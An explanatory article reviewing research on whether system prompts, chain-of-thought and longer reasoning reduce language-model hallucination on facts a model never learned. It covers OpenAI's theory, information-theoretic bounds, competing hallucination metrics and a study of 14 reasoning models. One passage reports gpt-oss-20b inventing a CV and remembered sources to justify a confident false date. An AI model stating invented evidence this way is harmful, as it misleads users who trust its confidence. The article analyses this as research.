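# Whether system prompts and chain-of-thought reduce hallucination when a language model lacks the knowledge

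## What it means for a language model not to know an answer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions fit that writing well. Fluent text can still be false, and when a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers and developers call it a hallucination. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong.

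Developers who build products on these models often try to prevent such answers by changing only the prompt. They write a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to admit when it does not know, or they ask for a chain-of-thought, text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain-of-thought by default. How much these methods help depends on why the model gave a wrong answer, and the hardest case is a fact that the model never learned and cannot look up.

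The knowledge a model retains from training is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's weights, or parameters. A model can also draw on text in the prompt, such as an attached report, or on a web search. To test parametric knowledge alone, researchers ask questions without providing documents or search, a task that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named closed-book question answering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built a recent example, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from 6,000 short questions on 42 topics. The model gets no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstention, in which the model declines to give a definite answer.

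In this setting, a hallucination is a wrong answer where the model could have abstained. Other papers define the term differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve it for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. By that definition, a model trained before the Paris Olympics that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would limit the term to confident errors. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it that way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

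### Never learned, hard to retrieve, or simply missed

A language model may not know a fact because its training text omitted it or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. According to OpenAI, models are most prone to error on facts that follow no pattern, such as a pet's birthday. A model that did not learn the date can only guess one, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors there disappear as models grow.

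Other facts are stored in the weights, but the model fails to recall them when asked an ordinary question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the name or date, and had it either continue the text or answer a question placed at the end. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses on either task were right. Then they removed the passage and asked about the same fact in plain questions, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain-of-thought they failed to reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Giving a model a hundred words of lead-in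 is a generous test of storage, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts that the passage did not make easy to guess. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in training, so the result is little guide to how models handle more obscure facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts inside three small open models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A developer who saw only these outputs would have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

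A model can also give a wrong answer when the fact is readily available to it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested small models on questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, and found that they got 4–12% of those questions wrong under a new prompt that demanded accuracy.

These failures look identical from the outside. Kim and colleagues propose testing a model by rephrasing the question and varying the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints, to see whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, the knowledge was accessible. Otherwise, the knowledge is either absent or out of reach, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. They treat the share of questions that are never answered correctly as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since one more rephrasing might always have worked. The test can also mistake a lucky guess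 for knowledge, because it accepts a single correct response among hundreds of combinations of wording and settings.

The distinction matters because a prompt can have a different effect in each case. If the model never learned the birthday, an instruction to think carefully does not supply the date, and neither does the chain-of-thought, since the model generates it from the same weights and input. Without a lucky guess or a clue from related facts, the model can improve only by declining to answer. If the date is stored but hard to retrieve, intermediate text may provide a cue that the bare question lacked. If the date is readily available, a change of wording may be enough to correct or cause a mistake.

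The measurements fit this picture fairly well. In the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. For facts that were not stored, the figure was 5–15% or 5–20% (the paper gives both ranges). Calderon and colleagues suggest that those successes came from inference, educated guesses, or facts that their storage test had missed. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models and likewise found that methods for correcting hallucinations worked far better where some rephrasing could elicit the right answer.

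A developer writing a system prompt does not know in advance whether the model will know the answer to a given question. An instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" may keep it from inventing someone's birthday, but it may also keep it from giving a correct answer to another question.

### What developers advise

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build on the company's Claude models, first recommends giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know", which Anthropic writes "can drastically reduce false information". The sample prompt includes a report on a corporate acquisition, so the model has a document to check against, which is much easier than answering a closed-book question. An older Anthropic guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, had a closed-book example. Its system prompt tells Claude to say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it lacks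 the information for a confident answer, and the user then asks for the capital of Burkina Faso. A large model has almost certainly learned that fact, so the example shows how to word the instruction but doesn't cover a question whose answer the model doesn't know. The older guide also advised developers to have Claude answer only if very confident, and to give it room to think before responding.

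In the version of *Reduce hallucinations* that was online in October 2025, Anthropic told developers to have Claude explain its reasoning step by step before the final answer, because this "can reveal faulty logic or assumptions". The current guide instead tells them to read a summary of the model's thinking when an answer looks wrong. Anthropic presents both as ways for a human reader to catch mistakes, and does not claim that the reasoning will supply a missing fact.

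The 2025 version ended by saying that the techniques significantly reduce hallucinations but "don't eliminate them entirely", and that developers should always validate critical information. The current guide no longer includes that sentence, but it still opens by saying that even the most advanced models can produce factually incorrect text. None of these guides includes a measurement, so a developer cannot learn from them how much the techniques reduce hallucinations or how many correct answers are lost as a result.

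### Knowing more and answering less

That drawback is easy to overlook because a model can give fewer wrong answers either by getting more questions right or by attempting fewer of them. Bang and colleagues state that abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge.

OpenAI published a clear example of a model making fewer errors by answering less often on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Wrong answers fell by almost two thirds while correct answers fell slightly, so the improvement cannot have come from answering more questions correctly. This compares two models rather than one model under two prompts, but a successful instruction to abstain should produce a similar pattern.

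Three measures of error are common, and the two routes affect them differently. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines 15.

- The wrong-answer share divides wrong answers by all questions: 45/100, or 45%.
- The false-answer rate divides wrong answers by the questions the model answered: 45/85, or 53%.
- The guessing rate divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right, that is, wrong answers plus abstentions: 45/60, or 75%.

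The share of questions the model answers at all, here 85%, is its coverage. Now suppose that some change to the model or its prompt brings the wrong answers down from 45 to 27. There are several ways that could happen:

| What changed | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-answer share | False-answer rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 40 | 45 | 15 | 45% | 53% | 75% |
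| 18 wrong answers become right | 58 | 27 | 15 | 27% | 32% | 64% |
| The model declines 18 questions it used to get wrong | 40 | 27 | 33 | 27% | 40% | 45% |
| The model declines two in five of its answers, right and wrong alike | 24 | 27 | 49 | 27% | 53% | 36% |

The wrong-answer share is the same in all three altered cases, including the one where the model abstains indiscriminately and loses 16 correct answers. The false-answer rate does not change in that case, because it falls only if the remaining answers are more reliable than before. The guessing rate is lowest in the case where the model is least useful. It is a useful measure of how often the model answers when it has no correct answer to give, but a model can lower it by refusing questions it would have got right. None of these measures is enough on its own to judge a prompt, which also requires the count of correct answers or the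 coverage.

Publications call all three the "hallucination rate". OpenAI and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) use the phrase for the wrong-answer share. Bang and colleagues use it for the false-answer rate, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the denominator in one of its two rates. Jackson and colleagues use it for the guessing rate, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. They report 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly and about half of them wrongly, so the 81% does not mean that four in five of its answers were false.

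Papers that use the same benchmark can still report different measures of hallucination. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents an open model family, uses the short-answer test from HalluLens but reports hallucinations as a share of all questions. One model in its table hallucinated on 54% of questions, answered 27% correctly and refused 19%. The formula Bang and colleagues use excludes refusals, so the same results give a hallucination rate of 66%.

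The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. GPT-4o therefore has a slightly lower false-answer rate. But as a share of all questions, Llama gave wrong answers to 8% and GPT-4o to 43%. GPT-4o also answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with 9% for Llama.

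## The birthday question: asking for a fact the model never learned

In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the same prompt three times: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai, one of the researchers, was born in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. OpenAI's technical paper on hallucination opens with this example.

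The second sentence of the prompt is a short version of the instruction that developers put in system prompts, and it did not stop the model from inventing a date. Three attempts at one question are only an illustration. The wording was also a weak test of the method, since it did not tell the model what to write if it didn't know, and the DD-MM format encouraged it to give a date. The paper tries to explain why a model produces a date it never learned, and why it still does so after developers have trained it to be a truthful assistant.

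### Why a base model produces a date at all

OpenAI's explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI set out to prove that a base model that fits its training text well must sometimes write falsehoods, even if the text contains none. A base model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but then it wouldn't reproduce the range of ordinary text, as pretraining trains it to do.

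The proof compares writing statements with sorting them into true and false. Take a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, and so are true, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we label a statement "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. OpenAI proves that

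$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{v}{w} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly. For a birthday, *v* is 2 because the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, and *w* is 364, so that term is tiny.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. If the model gives a false date a probability above 1/364, we wrongly label that date "true". False dates make up half the test and are spread evenly over 364 possibilities, so this mistake adds 1/728 to the misclassification rate for that question. The model will write that date at least one time in 364, which is twice as much. Giving a true date too little probability also leads to errors, because the missing probability goes to false dates instead.

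The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's own output. OpenAI calls δ a measure of calibration, but keeping it small is a much weaker requirement than the usual one, that stated confidence should match how often the model is right. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model systematically assigned those statements too much or too little probability, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would make that correction.

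Birthdays are hard to sort into true and false because they are arbitrary facts. In OpenAI's definition, each question about such a fact has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing in the model depends on it, so we can imagine the date being drawn after training. The model can then do no better on average than a coin toss at telling that person's true birthday from a false one. Doubling this misclassification rate of one half gives an error rate of one, which means that every unseen birthday the model states is wrong, apart from lucky guesses.

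How often will a question be about an unseen birthday? OpenAI borrows an estimate from Alan Turing: the probability that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a training set has ten birthday statements, five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. Two of the ten statements are about someone mentioned once, so the singleton rate is 20%, and we should expect about one in five further statements to be about somebody new. (With only ten statements, this would be a very rough estimate.)

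Putting these steps together gives the paper's bound for arbitrary facts. With *N* training examples and a singleton rate of *s*, any training method produces a base model that, with at least 99% probability, satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{w} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

For example, if 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are about people mentioned once, and δ is zero, the corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the base model must err at least 18% of the time. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8% because the estimate of what is missing is less certain.

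OpenAI also describes a method whose error rate comes close to this limit. It memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The method gives the correct birthday for people mentioned once, who matter only because their number indicates how many people the training text left out. A real model may also fail to retain a date it read once, which would add errors.

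The same method shows that, when asked for an unseen birthday, the model says "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer follows the question in the underlying distribution of text, and otherwise picks a date. People who write about a birthday usually know it, so a model that imitates them will usually state a date, whether or not it has learned the right one.

The proof assumes error-free training text, a single way of writing each fact, and questions that come up as often in use as in training. OpenAI expects errors in the text and multiple phrasings to cause more errors in the output, so the bound is conservative in those respects. The proof also assumes that facts are independent, which is less safe because many real facts can be partly inferred from others, such as a person's nationality from their name. The argument applies less to those facts. The proof covers only base models,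 so it cannot by itself explain why a chatbot like DeepSeek-V3 answered despite the condition "if you know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

OpenAI argues that such guesses persist because of how developers grade their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points more than an otherwise identical model that always abstains. The paper proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

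The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. On SimpleQA, for instance, that developer would choose o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini.

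*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, makes the same argument about accuracy scores. The original paper's remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt, so that guessing no longer raises the expected score when the model is unsure.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The benchmark survey shows that an incentive to guess exists, but it does not compare models trained under different grading rules, which would show how much the incentive matters. OpenAI writes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". gpt-5-thinking-mini's frequent abstentions also show that a developer can train a model to decline while most leaderboards still reward guessing.

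### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program imitates human text poorly because, by the inequality above, δ must be large when the error rate is zero and many facts are unlearnable. Training a model to abstain therefore moves it away from the text it learned to predict.

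OpenAI also doesn't think a model needs to be large to recognise its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to assess whether it has learned enough to answer.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable regardless of a model's architecture, training or prompt. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines a "ground truth" that disagrees with the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Using another model to correct the mistakes doesn't help, because that model is on the list too.

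In this proof, however, abstention counts as a hallucination. If a model responds "I don't know" to its assigned input, it is wrong because the truth is constructed to be some other answer. Mohsin and colleagues give a second proof about predicting whether a computer program will ever stop, a problem no algorithm can solve in every case, and there the model may output only yes or no. They discuss refusal but treat it as a sign of incompleteness. So their theorems establish that no model can answer every question correctly, which OpenAI accepts, but not that a model must state a falsehood when it could decline. Mohsin and colleagues also build the ground truth specifically to defeat the models, so we can infer little about birthdays from its existence.

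The two papers mostly agree about arbitrary facts. Mohsin and colleagues argue that a model of finite size has to compress what it learns, and that specific dates and numbers compress badly, so some will always be missing. The papers disagree about what the model must do when asked for a missing fact.

Declining may still limit the range of valid statements a model produces. OpenAI cites theorems by other researchers showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

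### Why a chain-of-thought cannot supply the date

Suppose a developer asks the model to think step by step about Kalai's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng, proves that this cannot help if the weights hold no information about the date. The proof uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a date drawn from 365 equally likely ones carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The mutual information between two things, written *I*, is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

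Let *A* be the correct answer to a given question, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while working on the question, and *R* the final response. *T* can include a long chain-of-thought, or many separate attempts that the developer combines by majority vote. The proof follows the route by which the true date could affect the response:

1. Each query to the model depends only on the question and on what the model has already written.
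2. Each piece of text the model writes depends only on its weights, the query and random sampling. The randomness has nothing to do with the date.
3. With the weights fixed, the model would therefore be equally likely to write any given chain-of-thought whatever the true date was. The date can affect the text only by having affected the weights during training.
4. The final response depends only on the question, the text written so far and perhaps more randomness.

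The date can thus influence the response only through the chain *A* → *M* → *T* → *R*. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that no step in such a chain can add information about where it started, which gives

$$I(A;R) \;\le\; I(A;T) \;\le\; I(A;M)$$

The response cannot contain more information about the date than the weights do, however long the model thinks.

To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Zhao, Hooi and Ng use Fano's inequality. Let *m* be the number of equally likely answers and *P* the probability that the response is not the correct one, counting abstentions as failures. Before we see the response, our uncertainty about the answer is log₂ *m*. Afterwards it is log₂ *m* − *I*(*A*;*R*). That remaining uncertainty has two parts. Whether the response was correct accounts for at most one bit. If it was correct, nothing else is uncertain, and if it was not, which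 happens with probability *P*, at most log₂ *m* bits remain. So

$$\log_2 m - I(A;R) \;\le\; 1 + P\log_2 m$$

Rearranging this, and replacing *I*(*A*;*R*) with the larger *I*(*A*;*M*), gives

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;M) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

For a birthday the model never learned, *I*(*A*;*M*) is zero and there are *m* = 365 possible answers, so the error probability *P* is at least 1 − 1/8.51, or about 88%.

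That limit is looser than it needs to be, because the derivation allows a full bit for whether the response was correct. Here we can calculate the chance of a correct answer directly. If the weights and prompt hold no information about the date, the response is statistically independent of it. Any date the model names then has a 1 in 365 chance (0.27%) of being right, whether the model replies immediately or after ten thousand words of chain-of-thought.

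The general formula is useful mainly as an upper bound on accuracy. Suppose the model had learned the month of someone's birth but not the day. Knowing the month provides about 3.6 bits of information, so the formula allows an accuracy of up to 54%. But the model could do no better than guess a day within the month, which would be right about 3.3% of the time.

Repeated guessing doesn't solve the problem either. If a model made 365 independent random guesses, there would be a 63% chance that the right date was among them. But nothing in the model would distinguish that date from the others, so someone would need to look up the birthday to identify the correct guess.

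Chain-of-thought can help when the prompt already contains the information needed to answer. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because the date isn't in the prompt and the model never learned it.

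Zhao, Hooi and Ng call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information but fails to use it, and information-limited if the information is weak or absent. Many real questions fall between the two. A science question may require both recalling a principle and applying it, and thinking longer can help with the application but can't supply a missing principle. The bound is also weaker when some answers are much more likely than others. If 90% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model can score 90% by always saying "yes", without knowing anything about the individual cases. Birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year, so always guessing the most common one gains almost nothing.

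### Why the same limit applies to a system prompt

In the proof, a system prompt is part of the query, and the theorem covers any query written without using the answer. Prompts such as "You are a careful biographer", "check your facts" and "say so if you are unsure" meet this condition because they were written without reference to Kalai's birthday. They can change which date the model names, or whether it names one, but any date it names still has at most a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

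The limit no longer holds if the prompt carries information about the answer. A developer might paste in a biography, or mention that Kalai was born in autumn, and the season alone would improve a random guess to about 1 in 91. If a developer tried many wordings and kept the one that produced the right date, that choice would also add information, because the developer had to know the date to make it. Search adds information too. Zhao, Hooi and Ng show that with an outside source, the ceiling becomes the information in the model and the source combined, which can be much higher.

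Without any such help, a system prompt can still change the number of wrong answers. If a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people it never learned about and always names a date, about 997 answers will be wrong. If an instruction gets it to abstain on 900 of them, about 99.7 of the other 100 answers will be wrong on average. The wrong-answer share (out of all questions) falls from nearly 100% to about 10%, but the false-answer rate (out of the answers given) is still 99.7%.

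### What the bound leaves open

The information bound limits how much a response can reveal about the answer, but it does not guarantee that the model will use the information it has. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, chain-of-thought recovered stored facts that the model could not recall directly. This does not violate the bound, because the weights already contained those facts.

The bound also does not determine whether the model will decline to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng say that they observed changes in how often models answer, but that these changes do not follow from their theory. In principle, a model with no information about a date could still have information about whether it learned the date in training, because that is a fact about its weights. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers are a crude example. They don't help us work out when Kalai was born, but they suggest that the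 model had not reliably learned his birthday, and we can see this without looking anything up.

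## More thinking time on closed-book questions: a test of 14 reasoning models

Extra thinking cannot supply a fact that a model never learned, but it can change how often the model answers anyway. A longer chain-of-thought gives the model more chances to detect that it lacks the fact, but also to settle on a guess.

Earlier research on chain-of-thought focused on whether it raised scores. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of the same task with and without it from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought added 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the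 question or the response. They suggest that chain-of-thought helps a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the steps, which recalling a date does not require. This is only indirect evidence of how chain-of-thought affects a model that lacks the knowledge, because the tasks they classed as encyclopedic usually came with documents to read.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* directly tests the effect of more thinking time. "Test-time scaling" means using more computation when a model answers a question, rather than during training.

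### How the test worked

Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions from three benchmarks. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble web searches ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require a model to combine facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that has learned both facts may still need to think to connect them, so extra thinking is most likely to help on FRAMES.

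Different models offer different ways to lengthen their thinking:

- Five OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open model gpt-oss-20b) have low, medium and high effort settings. Grok-3 mini, from xAI, has only low and high.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The budgets ran from 256 to 2,048 tokens for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.
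- For five small open models, three of them trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 family, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking. They did this up to 12 times per question.

The prompt told most models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions, so the researchers removed it for those two. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers compared 300 of its grades with human judgements and found two disagreements.

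The paper reports changes in accuracy and in the share of all questions answered wrongly as percentages, but they are percentage points. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA more than doubled, from 20.1% to 41.4%, when it went from almost no thinking to low effort, and the paper reports this as a 21.3% improvement.

### Accuracy rose early or not at all

Once a model was thinking, more thinking usually made little difference to accuracy. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its thinking and gained less than two points. The scores of small models such as Qwen3-14B rose and fell with no clear trend as the researchers added more "Waits".

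Some models did gain at first. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b improved by 3–5 points between low and medium effort. At high effort they more than doubled their thinking again but did not improve further. Both Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. Their gains on FRAMES were larger.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng attribute the Gemini gains to the smallest budgets running out before the model had finished thinking. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, stopped there and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it went on to 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Google provides only a summary of the model's thinking, so we can't see exactly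 where it stopped, but the totals support this explanation. Of the FRAMES questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered wrongly with 256 tokens but not with 512, it answered 71.5% correctly with 512, so for those questions it already had the facts and needed more tokens to use them.

The experiment can't rule out small gains elsewhere. With 800 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points, although asking the same questions at each setting makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Several of the changes in wrong answers were much too large for sampling error to explain.

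### Wrong answers rose in some models and fell in others

| Model | Change in thinking | Change in wrong-answer share on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini (no instruction to abstain) | low to high effort | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger budget | up more than 5 points |
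| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | added "Waits" | down more than 12 points |

Trends were similar on the other two benchmarks. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric but only 1.7 on FRAMES, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by about 8 points on both. Claude Sonnet 4's fell little or not at all, and none of the other small open models benefited from longer thinking.

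GPT-5 mini used about 300 thinking tokens per question at low effort and 3,300 at high effort. At low effort, it got 22.1% of SimpleQA questions right and 40.6% wrong, and declined to answer 37.3%, although the prompt didn't mention that option. At high effort, it got more than 55% wrong.

GPT-5 did much better at low effort, with 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also calculated an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions a model attempted. GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% as its thinking grew tenfold. If wrong answers rose by 9 points while the F-score barely moved, correct answers can have risen by only two or three points. On this rough calculation, about one in five of the additional answers was right, compared with nearly three in four at low effort, so GPT-5 had already answered most of the questions it could answer reliably.

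### The models mostly changed how often they answered

To find out where the new errors came from, Zhao, Hooi and Ng took the questions a model got wrong at only one of the two thinking lengths. They then checked whether its response at the other length was a correct answer or an abstention.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, the share was over 85%. Longer thinking therefore mainly led the model to attempt questions it had previously declined, many of which it got wrong. It seldom replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

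Where errors fell, the explanation was similar, as the models mostly abstained instead of finding the correct answer. Of the SimpleQA errors that Grok-3 mini made at low effort but avoided at high effort, 93.1% became abstentions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%. Even after this improvement, the model gave more wrong answers than other small models such as Qwen3-8B.

Some of the switches in this analysis may be due to chance, because a model may answer a question on one attempt and decline it on the next with the same settings. Comparing two runs at the same effort would show how many. Chance could hardly produce a net rise of 25 points, though. A bigger weakness is that nobody has explained why longer thinking makes gpt-oss-20b answer more often and Grok-3 mini less often. Zhao, Hooi and Ng leave the causes to future work, so a developer can't predict whether longer thinking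 will make a new model answer more or less often without testing it.

The researchers also tried spending the extra computation on separate attempts. Five models answered each question up to 15 times, and the most common response won. Accuracy changed little for most of them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA. But wrong answers fell for all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions, including 73.9% of GPT-5 mini's on SimpleQA and 96.7% of Qwen3-8B's. (Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric was an exception, with two thirds becoming correct answers.)

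A likely reason is that wrong guesses vary and split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same option. DeepSeek-V3, for example, didn't know Kalai's birthday and named a different date each time. For GPT-5 mini, fifteen short attempts reduced errors and one long attempt increased them.

### How a tentative date became a confident one

One SimpleQA question asks when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and answered "I don't know".

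At high effort its chain-of-thought also began with doubt, but it continued for much longer:

1. It suggested 2008 and 2004, and noted that it had no internet access.
2. It asserted that AAAI had started naming fellows in 2001. This was false, and it ruled out the correct answer.
3. It proposed that AAAI had recognised Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005".
4. It then claimed to recall reading a sentence that announced the award in 2005, and added that this "might be correct".
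5. It supposed that his CV listed the fellowship under 2005, and claimed to remember his name on AAAI's own list for that year.
6. It wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that as its answer.

While reasoning, the model quoted the instruction to answer only when sure and repeatedly wrote that it needed to be certain. But it had no CV or website to consult, so each supposed check was more text generated from the same weights. It then treated the agreement between these invented details as evidence.

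Zhao, Hooi and Ng compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, where the final wrong answer appeared earlier at high effort than at low effort. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The answer was also repeated more often in the longer reasoning.

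The wrong answers they describe as appearing earlier do so only as a proportion of the reasoning's total length. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on SimpleQA was over eight times as long at high effort, so a wrong answer 17% of the way through came after roughly three times as many tokens as one 46% of the way through the shorter reasoning. The model also wrote much more after reaching its wrong answer, which still fits the idea that it spent most of its extra thinking on supporting a guess.

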